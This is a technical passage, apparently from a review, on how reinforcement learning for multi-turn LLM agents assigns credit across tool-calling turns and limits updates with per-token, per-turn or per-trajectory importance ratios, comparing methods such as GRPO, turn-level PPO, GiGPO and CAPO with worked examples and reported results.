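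The turn-level state lacks the same information, since it is the same history taken at the start of each turn. If a hidden service failure made the token-level process non-Markovian, it would make the turn-level process non-Markovian too. Partial observability is a difficulty for agents, but it is no reason to prefer either tokens or turns as the unit of action. Liu and colleagues themselves condition their policy on the task prompt and every observation so far. Only their argument about variance still holds up, and it is a claim about how well a method can estimate credit, which needs experiments to settle.

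A state can also satisfy the Markov property and still be awkward to learn from. When the coding agent begins its last turn, its history holds 38,000 tokens after the prompt. Much of that may be obsolete, such as the contents of a file the agent has since rewritten. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that models should receive a compact state instead of the sequence of past actions. In programming, this would mean showing the model the current code, so that it doesn't have to work out the result of all its earlier edits. The paper's experiments compare models trained both ways with the same algorithm, on synthetic tasks for which a compact state is known.

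In such tasks the designer can guarantee that the compact state leaves out nothing relevant, but there is no such guarantee for an agent working in a real repository. If a summary omits an error message that later matters, the model will get the same input in two situations that are likely to turn out differently, whether its actions are tokens or turns. Keeping the full history makes the input longer, but it avoids this problem as long as all of it fits in the model's context.

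## How does credit reach the right decision across many tool calls?

Even when the state includes the full history, training has to estimate how much each turn contributed to the result. The token-level and turn-level gradients are equal on average, so much depends on how noisy these estimates are and which turns the errors affect.

### One advantage for the whole trajectory

Suppose a coding agent searches a repository for a function that does not exist, runs a test whose output reveals the bug, and then makes the edit that fixes it. If half the attempts in its group succeed, GRPO assigns all three turns the same advantage of 1. If another attempt in the group runs the same test but gets the edit wrong, the test call in that attempt receives an advantage of −1.

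This credit is still right on average. Suppose the useless search lowers the chance of success from 50 to 40 percent because it uses up one of a limited number of turns. Over many attempts that include the search, its average advantage is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training makes it less likely. But outcomes vary so much that it would take about 100 such attempts to bring the standard error of that average down to 0.1, and groups often contain only 8 or 16 attempts.

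*ProCAP* (2026) describes a second limitation. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, all the advantages are zero, so the outcome contributes nothing to the update. If an agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, about 66 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. Any progress in those attempts then has no effect on the update, even if some found the bug and failed only at the last edit.

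Li and colleagues, who developed Turn-PPO, found that GRPO training on agent tasks often collapsed abruptly. They trained small Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Three of their five combinations of model and task crashed. Both Sokoban runs crashed, one with a 3-billion-parameter model and the other with a 7-billion-parameter model. So did a WebShop run in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote long reasoning before each action. The same model trained on WebShop without crashing when it skipped the reasoning.

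They tried several remedies on the WebShop run. Removing the division by the standard deviation, which they suspected of causing large swings in the advantages, did not help. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point had little effect. Filling each batch with more questions and fewer attempts at each delayed the crash but did not prevent it.

Li and colleagues attribute the crash to how GRPO estimates advantages. It treats unequal turns alike, and its estimates are especially noisy when the environment is unpredictable. They argue that this makes the model overtrain on easy turns. The failed remedies are evidence against some other explanations, but they don't show that this one is correct. PPO, which uses a critic, avoided the crash in all three cases even with each token as an action, so a critic was enough to prevent it.

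Stricter limits on the updates can also prevent a collapse. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) saw GRPO collapse after about 160 training steps on math problems with a Python tool. It became stable when each update left out the tokens whose probabilities had moved too far, even though all the tokens in a trajectory still had the same advantage. Uniform credit therefore doesn't always lead to a collapse, though it may make one more likely.

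To give each turn its own credit, a method needs information that a single outcome does not contain. The main repairs get it in different ways:

| Repair | Source of information about a turn | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GAE over turn boundaries | Change in the critic's prediction from one turn to the next | A critic that is accurate at the start of each turn |
| Skip-observation GAE | Change in the critic's prediction from one generated token to the next | A critic that is accurate at every generated token |
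| Grouping by state | Results of other turns that began in the same state | States that recur |
| Extra continuations | Success rates of new attempts from a point in the trajectory | More attempts, and an environment that the program can restore |
| Turn-level rewards | A separate score for each turn | A rule, a judge or another signal |

### A critic with two kinds of transition

A critic can give different turns different credit because its prediction changes as the attempt goes well or badly. At the token level, however, most transitions add one token, while a few also add a whole observation. The critic's prediction should usually change very little in the middle of a sentence, but it may need to change sharply when a test result arrives.

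Li and colleagues argue that this mixture makes the critic "regress toward an averaged value," so its predictions suit neither kind of transition and the advantages computed from them are less accurate. Their turn-level critic handles only one kind of transition.

The argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues support it with final rewards and do not measure the critic's errors at either kind of transition. Some averaging is also correct, because just before a test runs, the critic should predict the average over the test's possible results.

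The mechanism also depends on how the critic learns. Li and colleagues had to set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 in their token-level runs. With those settings, the critic's target at every token is the final reward, so it is never trained to make its predictions before and after an observation agree. The training data is still imbalanced. In the 20-turn coding example, only 1 in 500 generated tokens begins a turn, so positions inside turns dominate the critic's loss. A turn-level critic trains only on the 20 positions where its predictions matter.

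### GAE over turn boundaries

Turn-level GAE uses the critic's prediction $V(h_n)$ from just before the model writes turn $n$:

$$\delta_n = r_n + \gamma V(h_{n+1}) - V(h_n), \qquad \hat A_n = \delta_n + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{n+1}.$$

For the last turn, $\delta_N = R - V(h_N)$. The critic's prediction, $V(h_N)$, is the baseline for judging the turn, so its timing matters. If the critic made its prediction after reading part of the turn, the baseline would already reflect a good choice in that part, and the choice would get less credit. Hou and colleagues tested two whole-turn methods that trained less well than their token-level one. Both methods took the value from the turn's own tokens, so the experiments did not test Turn-PPO's version.

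Hou and colleagues keep the token as the action and change only what happens at an observation. Ordinary GAE compares the last token of a turn with the next token in the text, which belongs to the observation. Their skip-observation GAE compares it with the first token of the next turn. If $V(a)$ is the critic's prediction as the model is about to write token $a$, the advantage at the last token of turn $n$ is

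$$\hat A(a_{n,L_n}) = \underbrace{r_n + \gamma V(a_{n+1,1}) - V(a_{n,L_n})}_{\text{residual across the observation}} + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A(a_{n+1,1}).$$

The calculation within a turn stays the same. Skipping the observation keeps predictions made halfway through a tool result out of the estimate, and it prevents a long result from weakening the link between turns. With $\lambda = 0.999$, stepping through 1,500 observation tokens would reduce the weight of everything after them to about 22 percent.

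Hou and colleagues write that this filters out the randomness of the environment's feedback, but it does so only partly, because the critic's prediction at the start of the next turn still depends on the observation. That dependence is useful, since a test that reveals the bug should raise the prediction.

### A three-turn example

The table below uses the earlier example of the agent that searches without success, runs a revealing test and then makes the right edit. To keep the arithmetic short, each turn has two tokens, the first of which chooses the action and the second of which completes the call. The attempt succeeds, half the attempts in the group succeed, and $\gamma = 1$. The critic's predictions are invented, and the token-level rows use skip-observation GAE. Cells with two numbers give the value for the first token, then the second.

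| | Turn 1: useless search | Turn 2: revealing test | Turn 3: right edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic before the first token | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Critic before the second token | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token-level GAE, λ = 0 | 0.00, −0.10 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Turn-level GAE, λ = 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Token-level GAE, λ = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.10 |
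| Turn-level GAE, λ = 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The last row comes from working backward from the edit, whose advantage is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The test's advantage is its own residual of 0.30 plus 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.57. The search's advantage is −0.10 + 0.9 × 0.57, or 0.41.

With $\lambda = 0$, both forms of GAE give the useless search a negative total, but the token-level form gives most of the credit for the test to its second token. The test output arrives only after that token, so the jump in the critic's prediction appears there, and the token where the model chose the test gets 0.05. A larger $\lambda$ passes more credit back to earlier tokens, but in a 500-token turn even $\lambda = 0.9$ would leave the first token with almost none.

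Token-level PPO therefore needs a $\lambda$ very close to 1, while turn-level PPO can use a lower one. Li and colleagues found that turn-level training was stable with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. Even a small reduction in either setting made token-level training diverge.

In the last two rows, which have the more realistic settings, the useless search still gets a positive advantage because the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts would have to correct this, as they do in GRPO.

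### The cost of a reliable critic

A critic adds new ways for training to fail. Li and colleagues had to give it a learning rate 5 to 10 times that of the policy, and small changes to either rate could destabilize training. But a critic can judge a single attempt, while GRPO has to compare a group of attempts at the same problem. PPO, which uses a critic, can therefore train on many more different problems with the same number of attempts.

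Hou and colleagues rely on this to train with one attempt per prompt, and their experiments show that the results depend on how the critic is trained. They pretrained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers because training them produced very large gradients. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method scored 97.3 percent on the AIME 2025 math competition. The score was 95.0 percent with one critic update per policy update and 90.6 percent when they trained the whole critic. Replacing the critic with an average of recent rewards for the same prompt lowered the score to 79.8 percent.

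A critic doesn't always beat a group comparison. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks can take up to 50 steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO, which uses a critic, succeeded on 54 percent of tasks, while GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, succeeded on 73 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80 percent to GRPO's 78.

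### Comparing turns from the same state

Feng and colleagues propose a method, GiGPO, that gives credit to individual turns without a critic. All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same situation, and many later return to the same page or room. GiGPO finds these repeated states after the attempts have finished and compares the actions taken in each one. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, it first computes the discounted return from that turn on:

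$$R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k^{(i)}.$$

Let $G(\tilde s)$ be the set of returns from every turn that began in state $\tilde s$. The turn's advantage combines two comparisons,

$$A_t^{(i)} = \underbrace{\frac{R^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(N)})}{F}}_{\text{whole attempts}} + \omega\,\underbrace{\frac{R_t^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(G(\tilde s))}{F_{\tilde s}}}_{\text{turns from the same state}},$$

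where $N$ is the number of attempts, $R^{(i)}$ is the total reward of attempt $i$, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments. The divisors $F$ and $F_{\tilde s}$ are either the standard deviations of the returns or 1.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back to the results, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page and never finds the product. If the wrong click comes three turns before the purchase, the right click one turn before it, and the discount is 0.95 per turn, the returns are 0.86 for the wrong click, 0.95 for the right click and 0 for going to the next page. With a divisor of 1, the corresponding advantages are 0.25, 0.35 and −0.60.

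The wrong click correctly ranks below the right one, but it still gets a positive advantage because it belongs to a successful attempt. The two clicks have different returns only because of the discount.

The gains over GRPO were nevertheless substantial. With a divisor of 1 and an average over three random seeds, the success rates were:

| | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8% | 86.1% |
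| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second in a training step of around six minutes. When Feng and colleagues removed either comparison from the advantage, performance fell considerably.

GiGPO works only to the extent that states recur. Throughout training, more than 65 percent of states in ALFWorld recurred. But a coding agent can change a repository in so many ways that two attempts may never have identical files after their first edits. A turn from a state that occurs only once gets credit only from GRPO's comparison, not from the second one. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states, but that would mean comparing turns whose chances of success differ for reasons other than the action taken. Even an exact match covers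 only the environment, so two matched agents on the same web page may have different histories in their contexts and different numbers of turns left.

A program can also make the comparison by running new attempts. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PROVER, which continues the task from the start and from the end of a selected segment of the trajectory. It estimates the segment's advantage as the success rate from the end minus the success rate from the start. If the result is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in that segment. This measures a decision's effect more directly than a critic does, but it requires extra attempts, and each must begin with the environment in the state it had at that point in the trajectory.

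### Rewards for individual turns

Some tasks show how well an agent is doing before it finishes. A search agent's query may retrieve a page that contains the answer, or a tool call may fail because of its format. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to reward such an agent. It can receive a reward for the final answer only, a single reward at the end that also includes the scores of earlier turns, or a separate reward at the end of each turn.

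PPO can use separate rewards with very little change. If $R^I_n$ is the reward for turn $n$ and $R^O$ is the reward for the final answer, the token-level residual becomes

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} R^O - V_t & \text{at the last token of the trajectory,}\\ R^I_n + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t & \text{at the last token of an earlier turn } n,\\ \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t & \text{at any other token.}\end{cases}$$

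GAE then carries each reward back to earlier tokens. Without a discount, the total reward is the same whether it arrives turn by turn or all at once. A perfect critic would produce the same advantages in both cases, because the rewards the agent has already earned can be computed from the history. With an imperfect critic, rewarding each turn separately reduces noise, because the advantage estimate for a late turn no longer includes rewards from earlier turns.

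Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent this way, with another language model judging each turn. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones 44.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 43.2 percent when only the final answer earned a reward. The gain was small, but training was also much more stable over five runs. The agent used the required format in 99.9 percent of cases, up from 89.5 percent.

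Separate rewards hurt performance when credit could not pass between turns. When Wei and colleagues also split each trajectory into single-turn examples and trained on those, separate rewards lowered the agent's average to 29.3 percent. Agents trained on split trajectories often earned high rewards for individual turns but then answered wrongly.

For GRPO, Wei and colleagues compare several actions sampled from the same state at each turn. In a task of $K$ turns, the advantage of turn $k$ adds up the results of that turn and all later ones:

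$$A_{(k)} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{l-k}A^I_{(l)} + \alpha^{K-k}A^O,$$

where $A^I_{(l)}$ compares the rewards for turn $l$, $A^O$ compares the final rewards, and $\alpha$ is a discount. In a two-turn search task, the method answered 50 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33 percent when GRPO received the same kinds of reward as one sum. But with $G$ samples per turn, it needs $G^{K-1}$ trajectories. A task of 20 turns with eight samples at each would require more than $10^{17}$. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids a critic in another way, using discounted returns for each turn and additional shaped rewards.

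*ATTNSR* (2026) describes a method, AttnSR, that obtains turn rewards without a judge. A language model's attention weights determine how strongly each token draws on earlier text. The method starts from the agent's last turn and traces these weights backward. If $G[j,k]$ is the attention from turn $j$ to an earlier turn $k$ and its observation, the relevance of turn $k$ is

$$a_k = 0.85\sum_{j>k} a_j\,G[j,k], \qquad a_K = 1.$$

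After a correction that reduces the weight of recent turns, these scores become shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The reward at the end of turn $k$ is then

$$s_k = 0.25\,C\,(R-\bar R)\,p_k,$$

where $R$ is the outcome, $\bar R$ is a running average of outcomes, and $C$, between 0 and 1, is higher when the attention pattern is clear and consistent. Ordinary token-level PPO receives these rewards in addition to the usual one at the end. In a better-than-average attempt, the turns that later ones attended to most get the largest bonuses. In a worse one, they get the largest penalties.

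A misleading search result and a helpful one can both attract a lot of attention, so attention does not show that a turn caused the outcome. Still, success on 274 ALFWorld tasks rose from 91.2 percent with ordinary PPO to 97.1 percent with AttnSR. A control that simply gave later turns larger rewards reached only 92.3 percent, so how AttnSR distributed its rewards probably mattered. However, the control also lacked the factor $C$, and each method was trained only once.

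The gains were much weaker elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, success rose from 28.6 to 30.9 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On WebShop, success rose slightly while the average score fell. In ALFWorld, a method that used a language model as a judge solved only one task fewer than AttnSR.

### When uniform credit works better

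Concentrating credit on a few turns can make training worse. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to handle retail customer-service requests. A program graded each attempt by comparing the final database with the one the customer's request required. The researchers collected one batch of attempts, updated the model once under each way of distributing credit, and tested the resulting models on new tasks.

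The untrained model scored 0.522 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the final database met the requirements. Training with the same advantage on every turn raised the score to 0.563. Concentrating the advantage on turns in which the database moved toward its goal lowered the score to 0.510. Concentrating it on random turns gave a similar score, 0.513, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the two methods were equivalent.

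The reason appears to be that credit for visible progress missed most of the necessary turns. In 98 percent of attempts, all visible progress occurred in the one turn when the agent changed the database, but a successful attempt took five to eight tool calls. For example, the agent must look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can exchange an order, and these lookups don't change the database.

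This is strong evidence against rewarding only the turns with visible progress, though it comes from a single update. It doesn't count against using a critic, because a critic could raise its prediction after a useful lookup. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also tried giving each turn credit for all the progress from that point on, so that lookups before a database change receive credit too. This performed about as well as uniform credit. GiGPO and AttnSR also avoid the problem by keeping the reward for the whole attempt and adding turn-level credit to it.

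### Negative credit for tool calls

Uniform credit also has a problem specific to tools, which *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces through one common version of GRPO. In this version, the program copies each attempt's reward once for every turn before it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. With $S_i$ turns in attempt $i$ and $M$ turns in total,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i S_iR_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i S_i(R_i-\mu)^2, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

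The GRPO code released with GiGPO works this way, while the code for Search-R1 and AgentGym-RL counts each attempt once. Copying the rewards balances positive and negative advantages over all turns, but not over the tokens that make up tool calls. If $m_i$ is the number of those tokens in attempt $i$, their advantages add up to

$$\sum_i m_iA_i = M\sigma\,(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-),$$

where $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. The total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more of them per turn.

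Suppose three of four attempts succeed in three turns each, with 40 tool-call tokens per turn. The fourth fails after six turns, with 80 tool-call tokens per turn. The mean $\mu$ is 0.6, so each token gets an advantage of 0.82 in the successes and −1.22 in the failure. Summed over the 360 tool-call tokens in the successes and the 480 in the failure, the advantages come to about −294, even though most attempts succeeded.

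Counting each attempt once would not solve the problem, which arises because every call in a failed attempt receives that attempt's negative advantage. In this example the total would be about −624, because it would then depend on the number of tool-call tokens in each attempt, and the failed attempt also has more.

Retries make the imbalance worse. Agents are more likely to call a tool again after an error, and failed attempts contain more retries. If an agent corrects a broken command and later makes an unrelated mistake, training discourages the correction too.

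An update with a negative total may still be right, because failed attempts may contain more unnecessary calls, and training should discourage some of those. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* also reports that weighting attempts by their length lowers the total more than weighting them equally. This shift is not in itself an error, because the exact policy gradient requires counting every token equally. The case for actual harm rests on a training run with a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems, in which accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The agent called tools about as often as before, but fewer of the calls ran successfully.

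The proposed fix, TACA, first averages the advantages of all tool-call tokens for a prompt. If the average is negative, TACA raises every tool-call token's advantage by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example above, the advantages become 1.17 in the successes and −0.87 in the failure. This is in effect a bonus for calling tools, whether or not the task needs them. TACA therefore also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and adjusts the decision to use a tool accordingly. Finally, it trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier successes.

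Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 33.2 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9 to 43.5 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, removing any one of the three parts lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The correction to the advantages therefore seems to help, but more than a third of the improvement disappears without the replayed calls, which provide supervision that GRPO lacked.

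## Should updates be limited per token, per turn or per trajectory?

After assigning an advantage to each turn, a developer still has to decide how far one batch of trajectories may move the policy. PPO and GRPO limit this change with an importance ratio and a clipping interval. The ratio can compare the old and new probabilities of a token, a turn or a whole trajectory, regardless of how the method assigns credit.

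### Why old data need a correction

A policy gradient is exact only for trajectories that the current policy generated. *Let It Flow* puts generating trajectories at roughly 70 percent of the total cost of this kind of training, so developers try to get several updates out of each batch. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) describes how memory limits force a program to split each batch into smaller ones and update the model on them one after another. By the last update, the data come from a policy several updates old. Researchers call such data off-policy.

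Asynchronous training widens the gap because some processors generate trajectories while others update the model. Hou and colleagues point out that the model may change several times during a single trajectory.

The importance ratio corrects for this difference. Suppose the old policy ran a certain test in 10 percent of attempts and the current policy would run it in 12 percent. An average over the old attempts gives that choice too little weight, and multiplying its contribution by 1.2 corrects the average. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probabilities of tool results cancel because they are the same under both policies, so the ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios for the tokens the model wrote.

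### Clipping one token of a decision

Suppose a coding agent writes a 500-token turn that ends by running the right test, and the turn has a positive advantage. After a few updates, the token that names the test file is 25 percent more likely than it was under the old policy, while the others have barely moved. With the usual clipping interval of 0.2, token-level PPO stops raising that token's probability but keeps raising the other 499. The reward is for the whole turn, but PPO weights and clips each token separately. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a single ratio for the whole response is a more natural match for a reward given to the whole response.

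Limiting the change in each token's probability also barely limits the change in the whole turn's probability. If each of a turn's 500 tokens became 20 percent more likely, every ratio would stay within the interval, but the turn would become about $10^{39}$ times as likely.

A limit on the whole turn has the opposite weakness, since one token can block the update for all the others. If a formatting token doubles in probability and nothing else changes, the ratio for the turn is 2. Chen and colleagues make this argument against ratios for whole trajectories, where one token's change may stop the update for thousands of others.

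Li, Elmahdy and colleagues logged a failed run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool with token-level PPO. At steps 243 and 247, the ratios of formatting tokens varied widely. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became erratic and the share of valid tool calls collapsed, and then the gradient exploded. The ratios and the critic failed at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from this run which one caused the collapse. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues conclude that a turn-level ratio is not enough and add a second mechanism that weakens unreliable updates.

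### Measuring how far a turn has moved

Let $z_{n,i}$ be the logarithm of the importance ratio of token $i$ in turn $n$, and let $L_n$ be the number of tokens in the turn. The main candidates differ in how they combine these logarithms:

| Ratio | Formula | 500 tokens, each 0.1% likelier | 50 tokens, each 0.1% likelier | One token in 500 twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $\exp(z_{n,i})$ | 1.001 for each | 1.001 for each | 2 for one, 1 for the rest |
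| Exact product | $\exp\big(\sum_i z_{n,i}\big)$ | 1.65 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{L_n}\sum_i z_{n,i}\big)$ | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Square-root scaling | $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{L_n}}\sum_i z_{n,i}\big)$ | 1.02 | 1.007 | 1.03 |

The exact product of the token probability ratios is the true importance ratio of the turn-level MDP, but it is very sensitive to length. In a 500-token turn, it reaches 1.2 when the tokens become 0.04 percent more likely on average. In a 10,000-token trajectory, an average increase of 0.002 percent has the same effect.

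Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over a whole response and clips the response as a unit. *HISPO* (2026) says this design was motivated by the instability of token ratios and token clipping in long responses. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains a search agent with a method based on GSPO, explains that dividing by the response length reduces the variance of the ratio and keeps it on a comparable scale across responses of different lengths.

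However, the geometric mean is no longer a ratio of two probabilities for the response. It also needs a much narrower clipping interval, because with an interval of 0.2, the average token would have to become 20 percent more likely before clipping had any effect.

*HISPO* objects that GSPO treats an entire reasoning trace as one unit. For an agent, averaging over a whole trajectory can hide a large change in one turn. If every token in one of the coding agent's 20 turns becomes 2 percent more likely and the other turns don't change, the geometric mean is 1.02 for that turn but 1.001 for the trajectory. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues therefore compute the geometric mean separately for each turn. Their method is now called SO-PPO, though other papers call it ST-PPO.

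Their version keeps the token-level advantages from GAE, but the shared ratio changes what those advantages do. They prove that, when no clipping occurs, the gradient of a turn is

$$w_n\,\frac{\sum_i \hat A_{n,i}}{L_n}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n\mid h_n),$$

where $w_n$ is the turn's ratio and $\hat A_{n,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$. Every token thus receives the average advantage of its turn. In the earlier three-turn example, token-level GAE with $\lambda = 0$ gave the two tokens of the revealing test advantages of 0.05 and 0.25. With a shared ratio, both would receive 0.15. A developer who wants to keep the difference can use a variant called GSPO-token, which takes the size of the ratio from the whole sequence but computes the gradient from each token separately. *Glasseek* notes that it is numerically identical to GSPO when all the tokens share one advantage.

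### A ratio calibrated for length

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, look for a ratio that is clipped equally often in short and long turns. If the token log-ratios $z_{n,i}$ are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum over a turn of $L_n$ tokens has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{L_n}$. The exact product of the token ratios therefore falls outside a fixed interval more often in long turns. The geometric mean divides the sum by $L_n$, which reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{L_n}$, so it falls outside the interval more often in short turns. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{L_n}$ gives a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at every length. In a simulation comparing five exponents of $L_n$, the square root kept the share of clipped turns most even across lengths.

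Square-root scaling still leaves a shift that grows with turn length. On data from the old policy, the average log ratio per token, $\mu$, is slightly negative because the old policy chose tokens that it considered likely. Scaling turns this average into $\sqrt{L_n}\,\mu$. If $\mu = -0.0001$, the shift is about −0.0007 for a 50-token turn and −0.0022 for a 500-token turn. Wang and colleagues clip at 0.001 on either side of 1, so an average 500-token turn would already fall outside the interval.

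They solve this by subtracting the batch average $\hat\mu$ before scaling and adding it back afterward:

$$w_n = \exp\left(\hat\mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L_n}}\sum_{i=1}^{L_n}\big(z_{n,i}-\hat\mu\big)\right).$$

If every token in the batch becomes 0.1 percent more likely, this ratio is 1.001 for a turn of any length. If each token in a 500-token turn becomes 0.1 percent more likely while the average change across the batch is zero, the ratio is 1.02. The independence assumption is approximate but fits fairly well. During training on WebShop, the variance of the centered sums grew in proportion to $L_n^{0.90}$, where independence would give $L_n$.

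Wang and colleagues compared the forms on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using turn-level advantages throughout:

| Ratio | ALFWorld, tasks of a familiar kind (% solved) | WebShop (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 84.29 | 73.80 |
| Exact product | 74.29 | 68.72 |
| Geometric mean | 89.29 | 75.14 |
| Square root | 90.71 | 76.18 |
| Centered square root | 92.86 | 78.12 |

The exact product did worst, even though it is the theoretically correct ratio for a turn. The differences among the last three rows are small. In the main experiments, the full method's standard deviation across three random seeds was 1.44 points on ALFWorld and 1.17 on WebShop, which is about the size of the gap between neighboring rows.

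The width of the clipping interval mattered as much as the form of the ratio. Widening CAPO's interval from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered its ALFWorld result from 92.86 to 83.57, slightly below the token ratio's result, and its WebShop score from 78.12 to 69.33. Between 0.0003 and 0.003, the results stayed within about 1.5 points of the best. At the best setting, clipping removed about a quarter of the turns from the update. Comparing ratio forms is therefore fair only if each form's interval suits its scale.

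Wang and colleagues also tested the ratio's contribution separately by restoring token ratios and token clipping while keeping turn-level advantages. Performance fell on all four benchmarks. The ratio mattered relatively more on HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, while turn-level credit mattered more on the household, shopping and paper-search tasks.

### What an unbiased correction would require

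Wang and colleagues state that their ratio is a calibrated substitute for the likelihood ratio, not an unbiased importance-sampling correction. Token ratios don't provide an unbiased correction either. A token's contribution to the gradient should depend on how often the current policy would reach the text before it and how often it would then choose the token, but the token ratio corrects only the second probability.

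*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the correct weight for the token at position $t$ is the cumulative ratio

$$\rho_{1:t} = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\rho_j,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the ratio of the $j$-th token. This product includes every earlier choice but leaves out later tokens, which a ratio for the full sequence would include. The proof assumes that the text determines the next state. For an agent, the probabilities of tool results cancel in the ratio, so the product runs over the tokens the model generated. A turn-level ratio is also incomplete by this standard, because it ignores how the probabilities of earlier turns have changed.

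The exact correction is hard to use in long trajectories. If each of the coding agent's 10,000 tokens becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the cumulative ratio is 1.65 at the end of the first turn and about 22,000 at the end of the last. Most methods therefore use smaller weights, which introduces some bias.

This bias is more harmful when the data are older. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that token ratios often worked when training used fresh data. When a buffer delayed the data by two training steps, they led to unstable training, worse results and sometimes collapse. The paper's explanation is that the token ratio drifts further from the cumulative ratio as the policy changes.

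For moderately old data, however, the correction may matter less than the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, using the same clipping rule in both. On math problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary evidence, from single answers, suggests that GSPO works mainly by removing responses whose probability has changed too much, and less, if at all, by correcting the weights of the rest.

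### The return, the ratio and the mask

The developers of ROME moved three parts of the update to the turn at once, in what they call a chunked MDP, where a chunk is a turn. *Let It Flow* defines the three parts as follows:

- The return of chunk $k$ is the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every chunk between it and the end, and all tokens in the chunk share it.
- The importance ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios in the chunk.
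- A mask removes the whole chunk if the programs that generate and train disagree too much about its probability.

The mask is necessary because generation and training run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The baseline drops a token if the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability exceeds a threshold $H$. The chunked version takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the chunk and drops the whole chunk only if the mean exceeds $H$. According to *Let It Flow*, this loosens the mask, which then interferes less with the gradient.

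ROME's update also treats successes and failures differently. It applies no importance ratio to chunks from successful attempts. It weights chunks from failed attempts by the ratio or 1, whichever is smaller. If the tokens of a failed chunk have become half as likely on average, the update pushes them down half as hard. If they have become more likely, the cap of 1 prevents an extra-large push, which could move probability onto useless tokens.

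On a small subset of the training data, the chunked version had a steadier gradient than the baseline, which spiked abnormally. It also succeeded more often on both training and validation tasks. These curves support the combination but do not show which part helped. Because the baseline already used a geometric mean over the whole trajectory, the experiment compares a turn ratio with a trajectory ratio and provides no evidence against token ratios.

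### Where token limits did better

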